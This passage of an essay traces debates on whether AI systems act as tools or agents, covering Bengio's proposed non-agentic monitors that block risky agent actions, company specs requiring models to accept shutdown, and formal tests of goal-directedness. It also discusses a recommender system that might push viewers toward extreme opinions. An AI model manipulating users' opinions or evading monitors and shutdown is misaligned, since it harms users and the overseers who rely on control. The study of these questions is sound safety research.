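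Branwen also offered what he called a trivial proof that, with enough data, the best agent can't do worse than the best tool, since an agent that only ever reports is a tool. This is true of performance, but Karnofsky had recommended tools for their safety, and someone may reasonably accept a slower system so that they can reject its plans.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested a different way to avoid a single powerful agent in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. One might design a bridge, another look for faults in the design and a third order the steel. Other services would develop new ones, so that the collection could do anything an AGI could without any one system pursuing an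 open-ended goal. The services could act as well as report, because he limited the extent of their goals instead of forbidding action. The proposal's weak point is that the collection might behave like one agent, even though every part of it was bounded, if a master program kept sending each result to whichever service could best advance some larger goal.

### How the predictions turned out

Karnofsky's default picture looked right for a short time after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because ChatGPT only answered questions in text. But in 2011 he had found it hard to imagine a program learning general intelligence by trial and error, and thought people would probably have to understand the method first and write it down. Language models instead learned from enormous amounts of text, by a process that their developers only partly understand. They also have no separate step that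 lists actions and scores them, so nobody could turn one into a tool by leaving out the step after it. ChatGPT was limited to answering in text because OpenAI had not yet connected it to anything else.

The language-model agents that came later typically use the same basic loop as the master program Tallinn described in an email in May 2011. An ordinary program gives the model a task and prompts it for the next command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and prompts the model again. Developers also train models to work in such loops, so these agents are more than chatbots with a few lines of code around them.

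Branwen was right that AI would move from tools toward agents. Developers began turning chatbots into agents within months, and by October 2026 OpenAI was describing models that "take more consequential actions in the world", in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. His technical argument held up less well, because language models got most of their knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, with no choice about what to read. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, mostly came afterwards. Branwen had allowed for something like this when he called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and noted that GPT-3 could imitate agents although it had only learned to predict text.

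Drexler's record is mixed too. A few models translate, write programs and plan journeys, instead of a separate system handling each task. Yet people mostly use them for bounded jobs that end when the task is done.

Yudkowsky had said that nobody knew how to build some parts of Karnofsky's tool, including its understanding of what the user wants. Models have become fairly good at understanding this for ordinary requests, which makes the tool's summary easier to write than he feared. This ability doesn't help with plans whose consequences nobody can check.

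### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, returned to the idea of a non-agentic AI when agents were already spreading. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Unlike an agent, the system would be trained to explain events rather than bring them about.

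The proposal also separates what is true from what people say. A model trained to imitate people answers the question of whether a drug works with something a person might write. A Scientist AI should give the probability that the drug works, and treat widespread praise for it as another observation to explain. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

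Karnofsky's tool differs from an agent mainly in what it is allowed to do. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, counts both affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness among the pillars of agency, and the Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and very few affordances. This makes the proposal stricter but also harder to verify, because it is harder to check whether a program has goals than whether it is connected to a motor.

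Bengio and colleagues also answer Branwen's argument about learning. They say a system can use its predictions to design experiments without being trained as an agent. In the melting-point example, the most useful test is at the temperature where the predictor gives a 50% chance of melting, because that result gives a full bit of information. A simple rule can pick that temperature without the predictor having a goal of finding the answer.

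Bengio argued that a predictor is unlikely to develop goals by accident, because goal-directed systems make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors. This is reassuring only if training picks predictors more or less at random. Very few random arrangements of jointed blocks could follow a light, but Sims bred some that did by selecting those that scored well at it. So the rarity of agents among predictors matters less than whether being an agent ever helps a system to predict. In July 2026 LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a paper with a mathematical framework for a predictor that makes honest predictions without goals of its own.

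*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises an older difficulty. If someone asks a predictor how to cure cancer, an honest answer may be a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. Anyone who followed those steps would create a system with a goal, even though the predictor had none. The post also suggests that an agent that seeks out information would make a better scientist, which is close to Branwen's view.

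Bengio wants to use the predictor partly as a guardrail for agents. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he proposed using non-agentic AIs to monitor them. A monitor might estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. The threshold would have to be very low, because an agent that took 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% risk of serious harm, would have a 63% chance of causing such harm at least once.

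In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio went further, telling Wiblin (2026) that the honest predictor could itself become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the method would be so reliable in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter because leading companies are moving so quickly. Making the predictor an agent also brings back Tallinn's loop, this time added deliberately by people worried about safety. Even if the predictor has no goals, the whole system would choose actions for their results, so its safety would depend on the rule for choosing actions as well as on honest predictions.

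### Whose intentions the companies name

Companies that sell models that can act have to decide whose wishes those models should follow. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, and put "faithfulness to human intent" first among five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If a tutoring company tells the model to give hints and a pupil demands the answer, the model would normally follow the company's instruction.

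OpenAI has also tried to rule out some intentions of its own. In a March 2026 explanation of the Spec, it said it aims to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, he had worried that an earlier version implicitly assumed "that we are only dealing with tools". The worry seems fair, although the Spec doesn't treat models quite like ordinary tools either, since it gives them rules for choosing between the people who instruct them. OpenAI now wants models to use judgement where their instructions run out, and to use earlier conversations and other context to work out what people intend. This is much closer to what LeWitt asked of his drafters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI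 rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the revision also calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant", but, as with Cohen's changing names for AARON, the new name isn't evidence that the program has changed.

Microsoft emphasized control more. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code meant to guide the development of its own models from 2027 and keep humans in meaningful control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal reported that the models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

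Serving someone's intentions and staying under their control can conflict. A drafter who is sure she knows what LeWitt wanted might keep drawing after the gallery tells her to stop. A rule that she must stop is most useful when she has misunderstood him, which is also when she is least likely to see the need for it.

Both documents are evidence of what the companies intend to train. A model might still pursue something other than the values its developer wrote down, just as Sims's light-followers steered by something other than the score he used to breed them.

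### A drawing program with and without a plotter

Suppose a drawing program shows its pictures only on a screen, and then someone connects a plotter. Going by what happens after the calculation, the program has changed from a tool into an agent. Whether that is a useful thing to say depends on the program:

| Program | Screen only | With a plotter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noll's imitation Mondrian | Places bars by calculated chance | Does the same in ink |
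| AARON | Steers each line to its end point on an internal page | Also corrects the pen's drift, if sonar tracks it |
| The program that wants an even grey sheet, with its camera | Points out the palest patch | Fills the patch, and fills it again if someone rubs it out |

Noll's program fits neither definition well, because it never calculates which bar would be best. The plotter lets it act but gives it no goal. AARON steers its lines with or without the plotter, so its modest goal doesn't depend on being able to draw on paper. The grey-sheet program is the only one for which the connection affects whether it has a goal, because it uses the camera's view of what the plotter has drawn to choose its next line.

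In all of these cases it matters whether a person can reject the result before it takes effect, and Karnofsky's line does identify this. Cohen could reject results when AARON made a hundred images overnight, because he decided in the morning which to print. If a plotter had drawn them overnight, it would have used the paper before he could choose.

But this protection depends on somebody judging the results. Branwen described drivers who follow Google Maps as appendages of the program, because so many of them follow its directions that they change the traffic it reports on. An artist could use the grey-sheet program in the same way, drawing by hand instead of with a plotter, wherever the screen indicates. If she follows every instruction, the sheet will still turn grey, and she will soon fill in any patch that a visitor rubs out.

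## Testing whether a goal predicts what a system does, 2018 to 2025

We can say the grey-sheet program has a goal because we know how it works. Someone who saw only the moving pen would have to infer the goal from the lines. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to turn such inferences into calculations. Most start from Dennett's intentional stance and ask how much better they can predict what a system does by assuming it has a goal.

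### Reaction rules against goals

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed describing the same behaviour in two ways. A "device" description specifies how the system reacts to each input. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly does what would achieve it.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device. Newton's laws directly predict that it follows a parabola, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground wouldn't explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that can pick good moves without searching ahead. We can describe it in a few words by saying that it wants to win at Go, whereas a description of it as a device would be an enormous list of apparently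 arbitrary numbers.

To compare the two descriptions numerically, let *G* be the probability that the goal descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and *D* the probability that the reaction rules give to it. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small walled grid with four coloured balloons in it. The reaction rules could depend only on the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which makes 24 possible situations. The calculation adjusts to the triangle's habits after each move. In a new situation, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes left, the probability of left rises to 2/5 the next time that situation comes up, and to 1/2 the time after that if it goes left again.

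For the goal descriptions, a program works out the best moves towards each balloon from every cell. The calculation allows for the triangle making mistakes at an unknown rate, and averages over all possible rates and all four balloons. Suppose the triangle makes 20 moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon. The red-balloon description gives this path a probability of 1/21, so the average over the four balloons is at least 1/84. Moving at random would produce the same path about once in a trillion tries.

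The results are easiest to read as surprise, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. Surprise is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and lower surprise means a better prediction.

| Path | Surprise under reaction rules | Surprise under goals | Better description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
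| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1 (e^6.85) in favour of the agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal, at about 98,000 to 1, because it was much longer and the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident. Running in circles favours the device by hundreds of millions to one.

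The test classifies the random path as a device with probability 0.92. That is the answer we would want for a die, but it doesn't show that the reaction rules predict the path well. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have produced a surprise of 100 ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is lower than the surprise under either description. The test compares only those two descriptions, and it favored the reaction rules because they predicted the path slightly less poorly.

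Orseau and colleagues also tried a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall, much like Eby's drawing robot, and the test classified it as a device too. The goal descriptions covered only the four balloons, so the test never compared the reaction rules with the goal of avoiding walls, though Orseau and colleagues note that an observer may be tempted to say the triangle wants to do this.

Another path shows how much the result can depend on which goals the test includes. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another before reaching the first. When the goal had to stay the same throughout, the goal descriptions had a surprise of 92.1 nats, far worse than the 64.5 of the reaction rules. When the goal could change, their surprise fell to 30.3, and the verdict switched from device to agent. A formal test has to include that possibility explicitly, whereas anyone watching one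 of LeWitt's drafters would allow for a change of mind without thinking about it.

The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who initially thought agents were a thousand times rarer than devices would consider the two almost equally likely after seeing the direct path to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

### A goal for every behaviour

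The list of goals can also be too long. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that every system acts optimally for some goal if we can choose both the goal and the system's beliefs about its surroundings. For a deterministic system, there is always a goal for which only its exact behaviour is optimal. We can construct such a case by supposing the system believes that any departure from that behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of achieving the goal.

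A die can't have a goal that predicts its throws. Its behaviour is a mixture of many fixed sequences of throws, and if the mixture is the best possible, each sequence in it must be equally good. The die can therefore be optimal only for a goal that all the numbers it throws serve equally well. Absurdly, we could say that the program behind Noll's imitation Mondrian had the goal of putting exactly those bars in exactly those places, because the same starting number always gave the same picture.

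McGregor and colleagues say their theorem challenges approaches like the agents-and-devices test, because it means that agents can't be recognised by any special kind of behaviour. I think the test can meet most of this challenge by taking into account the length of the goal's description. A goal that lists every bar in Noll's picture is no shorter than the picture, and it doesn't help to predict what the program would draw from another starting number. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that such a goal would ever be a useful explanation. Their framework shows which goals are consistent with a behaviour, but doesn't rank them.

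Orseau and colleagues discuss a complication with counting length. In an ideal version of their test, a description would lose half its weight for every extra bit of length, and the reaction rules would include every possible computer program. One of those programs works out the best moves towards a goal and makes them. Describing an agent as a device would then add only the fixed length of the planning part, however long anyone watched. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, since planning usually does.

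In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo check whether the changes in a system's internal state are consistent with those of a rational agent updating its beliefs and acting on them. They do not compare predictions. Their method requires knowing the internal state, so it is not available to someone who only watches the pen move.

### Goals against guesswork

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by treating all its options as equally likely.

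Their main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Predicting that it always will would be too confident, so the method considers every level of success the mouse could have. For each level it takes the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. The score uses whichever of these policies predicts best:

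MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here *d* is a decision, *s* is what the system can observe when making it, *n* is the number of options, and π′ is a candidate policy. The sum runs over all decisions, and *E* is the average over what the system actually does.

For a single decision, each candidate policy picks an option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where *u* is the option's utility and β says how strongly utility affects the choice. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, setting β to ln 2 gives weights of 2 and ½, and so a probability of 0.8 for the cheese. The score is

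0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chose by tossing a coin would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese four times out of five would score 0.19, the same as one that went to it four times out of five, because the cheese's location would predict its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative in such cases if a positive one seems wrong.

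Doing well at an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues scored the best possible policies against the reward they were meant to earn. The score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, because more policies would have done well, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. They also used a neural network to find the best-fitting utility function. That score stayed between 32 and 36 because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, as they would if only those squares were rewarded.

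### A pen and two dice

MacDermott and colleagues didn't apply their formula to drawing machines, so the following two examples are only illustrations of how it would work there.

Suppose that before each stroke a pen chooses between two new regions of a sheet, picking the emptier one with probability 0.8, and that no choice affects a later one. The pen is then in the same position as the mouse, and scores 0.193 per stroke. Over 20 strokes it scores about 3.9, out of a possible 20 ln 2, or 13.9. The odds favour the goal over coin-tossing by about 47 to 1 if 16 of the 20 strokes go in the emptier region, and by about a million to one if all 20 do.

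When the formula is applied to the sum of two dice and any utility function is allowed, the best fit makes seven the most desirable sum and 2 and 12 the least desirable, and it predicts the frequencies exactly. The sum has an entropy of 2.27 nats, or 3.27 bits, as in the musical dice games. A uniform guess over the eleven sums has a cross-entropy of ln 11, or 2.40 nats. The dice therefore score the difference, about 0.13 nats per throw, and 30 throws score as high as 20 strokes of the pen.

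Nobody thinks a pair of dice has a goal, but it scores above zero if we record each throw as a sum, because seven is the most likely sum. If we record each throw as one of 36 equally likely pairs, the score drops to exactly zero, although the dice haven't changed. A loaded die that always landed on six would get the highest possible score.

MacDermott and colleagues point out the general problem that any fully predictable system gets the maximum score if its goals may refer to its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. They recommend looking for goals about the consequences of the actions instead, or penalising complicated utility functions. Looking at consequences isn't always enough. In the waltz game, on most throws each sum leads to a different bar, so the dice would seem to prefer certain bars just as strongly as they seem to prefer sevens.

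The formula compares a goal only with guessing that all outcomes are equally likely, so any uneven pattern can look like a preference. The agents-and-devices test is better in this respect because it also considers reaction rules. For a pair of dice, the rule "seven comes up one time in six, and two one time in 36" predicts the totals as well as any desire could, so adding a desire explains nothing more.

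In the same comparison, however, the pen's goal predicts its strokes no better than a reaction rule does. "Go to the emptier region four times out of five" is also a reaction rule, and it predicts the strokes just as well. The pen is therefore a borderline case, like the thermostat. The goal would clearly be the better description only if the pen had to reach the emptier region by a different route each time, as the triangle had to find its way to a balloon.

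Calculating the score requires trying out different policies in the system's environment, so a film of the *Senster* at work would not be enough. A low score may only mean that the researchers measured the wrong things. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean the system has none.

### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

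Nina Rajcic is almost certainly the artist of that name who made the works in SensiLab's *Posthuman Rituals*, a doctoral project at Monash University in Australia. SensiLab lists Jon McCormack, who had criticised artists for crediting programs with intentions, as one of the supervisors. *Mirror Ritual* is a round mirror with a hidden camera. A neural network classifies the viewer's expression as an emotion, and a computer-generated poem based on that emotion appears on the glass. If the viewer looks away, the poem disappears for good. Saying that the mirror wants attention, though natural, predicts the same thing as the rule "show a poem while someone is looking".

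Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples change MacDermott and colleagues' story about the mouse. In one, the grid has no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good at getting cheese, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as directed towards things it cannot affect. But the formula gives every behaviour a score of zero in this case, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and zero seems right when there is no evidence. Another example, in which both directions lead the mouse into a black hole, also gets zero, because neither choice affects the outcome.

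I think the missing cheese is a better objection, in the opposite direction. A hungry mouse might systematically search a grid with no cheese and still score zero for pursuing cheese. Perry's example of a man hunting for a pin that isn't there raised the same difficulty for the cybernetic definition of purpose. To give the search a positive score, we would have to measure something the mouse does affect, such as how much of the grid it has inspected.

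Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and it is also unclear whether cream cheese or legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. Each of these distinctions adds a condition to the goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit the goal equally well with or without it. Taylor made nearly the same complaint in 1950 about a torpedo that might be trying to touch the ship, to explode, or to sink the ship.

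Experiments can settle some of these questions. If the emptier region has always been further from the pen's last stroke, then "fill the empty areas" and "move away from the last line" predict the pen's movements equally well. A sheet where the emptier region is nearer would distinguish them. But there is always another condition to add, and no finite series of tests can rule out every one.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each choosing its moves partly according to what the other does. The diagram of causes then contains a loop, which the usual mathematics doesn't allow, and the methods that can handle loops quickly become too slow. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or can't smell the cheese well. This is a serious practical problem for AI systems that deal with people and with each other. Pask's *Musicolour* had the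 same problem, because the musician and the lights kept adapting to one another. The problem makes the goals difficult to calculate, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about them. Rajcic and Søgaard seem to recognise this, since they ask whether something that resists measurement is absent or the model is inadequate.

### Looking for the goal inside

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure goal-directedness by looking inside the language model Llama 2. They defined it as the probability of getting a policy by picking a reward at random and then a policy that earns it, divided by the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. A stricter version uses rewards that only a few situations provide, because earning those takes more foresight.

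To approximate this for a language model, Xu and Rivera trained some copies of Llama 2 to predict every token (a word or piece of a word) in a set of maths texts, and others to predict a single random token in each text. They treated the sparser training as more goal-directed. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from their internal activity, and it still worked on copies trained on a different set of maths problems. This is evidence that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but much weaker evidence about goals, since training a model to predict one token instead of all of them doesn't obviously give it a goal.

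Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is more general. Two systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means, so a classifier that recognises the goal in one may miss it in the other. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse might reliably find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese.

To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the networks don't encode their goals directly, which seems too strong a conclusion. They gave the classifiers the raw weights, while Xu and Rivera had used the activity that the weights produce, so the experiment doesn't test Xu and Rivera's method. It is also doubtful whether a network that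 sorts points into two groups has a goal in the sense that a mouse looking for cheese does.

### Relative to what?

The best reply to the main argument comes from Dennett, whose work inspired most of these measures. Rajcic and Søgaard think that anyone who follows him has to give up on objective measurement. But in *True Believers* (1981), Dennett called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although an observer can discern it only by using the intentional strategy and seeing how well it predicts. Observers can choose whether to use the strategy, but their choice doesn't determine whether its predictions come true.

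Dennett discussed the phrase in Rajcic and Søgaard's title. In a passage reproduced in *The intentional stance*, he imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, without thinking of them as having beliefs. He argued that this wouldn't make our beliefs exist only in the eye of a beholder too limited to predict us without them, because the Martians would miss real patterns in human behaviour that they could describe only by taking the intentional stance.

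The triangle that changed goals illustrates this reply. An observer who assumed a fixed goal would call it a device, and one who allowed for a change would call it an agent. The verdict depended on the observer's assumptions, but the second observer's assumptions were better because they predicted the triangle's path more accurately. Their predictions were 62 nats better than the first observer's and 34 nats better than those of the reaction rules.

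Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take a position between the two. They argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame, which consists of four choices:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin;
- which variables we use to decide whether it causes its own actions;
- what distinguishes a meaningful goal from a trivial one;
- which changes in its behaviour count as adapting.

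Without the third choice, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and the dice have a preference if we record sums but none if we record pairs.

A measurement that depends on a frame isn't arbitrary once someone has stated the frame. A passenger's speed differs relative to the train and to the ground, but everyone can agree on both figures. The comparison with physics is only partly reassuring, though, because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues haven't yet given a precise mathematical definition of a frame for agency. They also say it's unclear how to choose a good one.

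Rajcic and Søgaard concede much of this. They accept the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They also allow that a measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) could help with some of their examples, because it compares what a system does with the best it is capable of. They propose putting many agents into realistic simulations and watching for features such as persistence, without first assigning a goal to any of them. But someone still has to decide what counts as persisting, and at what, so simulations may not avoid the problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the critique and responds by examining a model's internal representations along with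 its behaviour.

For AI safety, the more pressing difficulty is that a description can predict well in familiar conditions and then fail in new ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that sometimes no amount of observation can prevent this. This is true even when the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise, and the system always chooses what it believes is best and is right about the effects of its choices in the conditions observed.

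Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. They construct two sets of beliefs that the AI might have about how treatment, blood pressure and outcome are related, both of which match everything that anyone has observed. Then doctors start giving patients a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under the first set of beliefs, treatment A now works for 20% of patients and treatment B for 80%, so the AI will choose B. Under the second set, A works for 80% and B for 40%, so it will choose A. An observer who has only watched the AI treat patients without the second drug can't tell which treatment it will choose.

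Sometimes, though, an observer can rule out an action without knowing which beliefs the system has. Bellot and colleagues give a condition, which the observer can check from the existing data, under which at least one action would be a mistake on every set of beliefs the system could have. If the dangerous action is among these, the observer can rule it out.

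## Testing whether a system would adapt to a changed world, 2022 to 2026

Watching the medical AI can't always show which treatment it will choose once doctors introduce the second drug. We can instead change the conditions, ideally in a simulation, and see what it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on such experiments. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy once its actions had different effects on the world. For example, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

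### The mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can set off left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse has learned the odds but can't tell where the cheese is on any particular occasion.

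If *p* is the chance of moving as chosen and *q* is the chance that the cheese is on the right, a mouse that sets off to the right gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it sets off right | Success if it sets off left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
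| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the chance that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that is after the cheese should start setting off to the left. It should also switch to the left if the ice gets so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. If both things change, it should keep setting off to the right, because it will probably slip to the left, where the cheese is likely to be.

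Suppose a second, clockwork mouse can only go right. At first both mice go right every time and get the cheese 70% of the time, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. After the cheese moves, the clockwork mouse still goes right, and its success falls to 30%. Kenton and colleagues make a related objection to the agents-and-devices test, that a single choice between two options is so simple that describing it in terms of a goal is no shorter.

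The change has to last long enough for the real mouse to learn about it from repeated trials. If an experimenter moved the cheese for only one trial, the mouse would go right as usual, and the experimenter would learn nothing about its goals. People are easier to test because someone can tell them about the change.

The same method can distinguish goals from means. The mouse's position matters to it only as a way of getting cheese, so if getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice.

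Kenton and colleagues turned this into a procedure that changes one feature of the world at a time, holds the others fixed and records which behaviours change. They proved that it correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals under some strong assumptions. One is that agents always make the best choice available, though real mice sometimes don't.

### The rock, the thermostat and their makers

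A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. If a plumber had picked the rock for the job, she would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, but then the plumber would be the one adapting.

A thermostat is a harder case because it does respond to the room's temperature. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. When the room is too cold, the thermostat switches the machine on, the room gets colder and the machine stays on. The thermostat alone therefore fails the test. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have wired the thermostat the other way round, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

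They say much the same about reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the policy is usually frozen, so it won't change if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining in the new conditions would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent by their definition, but the finished policy generally isn't.

They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is plausible, and it helps with Jonas's complaint that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo's purpose can belong to its engineers, who would have built it differently for a different target.

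However, the thermostat contributes nothing to the joint result, because its designers would pass on their own. Nearly every manufactured object, including a hammer or a pair of dice, passes if its makers count as part of the system. The conclusion is more informative about training and artificial evolution, because those processes can adapt without anybody redesigning the product.

### Correcting errors without adapting

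This test is stricter than the 1943 definition of purpose. Suppose a torpedo's heading is 10 degrees off, and each step normally halves the error. If someone connects the rudder backwards, each step instead increases the error by half, to 15 degrees and then 22.5. The torpedo keeps following the same rule while turning away from the ship.

The robot that tries to make a sheet evenly grey fails the test too. If a visitor fills its pen with white ink, the robot draws over a pale patch, finds it still pale and draws over it again. One of LeWitt's drafters would stop using her pencil if it started rubbing out lines.

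Saying that the robot has a goal is still useful, but the robot copes only with changes to the sheet, while the drafter can also cope with changes in what her own actions do. This difference matters to anyone trying to stop a system, because white ink is enough to keep the robot from darkening the sheet, whereas a system that adapted might look for another way to darken it.

Kenton and colleagues used their definition to re-examine a proposal for safer recommendation systems. A system that recommends videos might push viewers towards extreme opinions because extreme viewers' clicks are easier to predict. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the viewer's original opinions predicts, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. But developers commonly build such models from past viewers' clicks. If people started reacting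 differently to the recommendations, the click data would change, which would change the model and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to how it changes people's minds, which Kenton and colleagues treat as the sign that it is trying to change them. They add that Everitt and colleagues probably had a different kind of model in mind, and that the original diagram could not show which kind it was.

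### The test applied to the artworks

Kenton and colleagues did not apply their test to art. The answers below are thought experiments based on how each system worked.

| System | What changes | What stays the same | What would adapt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waltz dice game | A printer shuffles the bars, so each throw leads to a different one | The odds of each throw | Only the composer, by rewriting the number table |
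| *Musicolour* | The musician starts responding to dark lights by repeating herself | The rule for moving the thresholds | Only Pask, by rewiring the machine |
| AARON without Cohen | A wiring fault makes the turtle turn right when the program sends it left | The steering rules | Nothing |
| AARON with Cohen | The same fault | Cohen's aim for the drawing | Cohen, by fixing the turtle or the code |
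| Sims's evolution loop | The score rewards jumping instead of swimming | The wiring of each existing creature | The population, over many generations |
| Image generator after training | Viewers get tired of glossy pictures | The network | Nothing, unless developers retrain it |
| Image generator during tuning | Developers replace one score with another | The tuning method | The network |
| Language-model agent | A command that used to save files starts returning an error | The model's weights (the numbers set in training) | The agent's later commands in that session |

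*Musicolour*'s thresholds keep moving in response to what the musician has played, which makes the system look adaptive. But they would move in the same way whether or not the dark lights led her to try something new.

Cohen's career includes many real adaptations of the kind in the table. When AARON drew people standing on each other's feet, Cohen gave it a floor plan. Without him, it would presumably have kept drawing them that way. In 2005 he called AARON an assistant because he could change its rules and it couldn't, which is nearly the same criterion that Kenton and colleagues use.

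Sims's loop passes the test only if success means a high score. It adapted to the score Sims had written, so it kept breeding the falling towers until he changed the scoring procedure to better match what he wanted.

Saini and colleagues came close to running this test on image generators. When they tuned the same generator on a different score, the result was different, so the tuning process adapted to the measure of success. A finished generator cannot adapt this way, even though it corrects its unfinished picture at every step.

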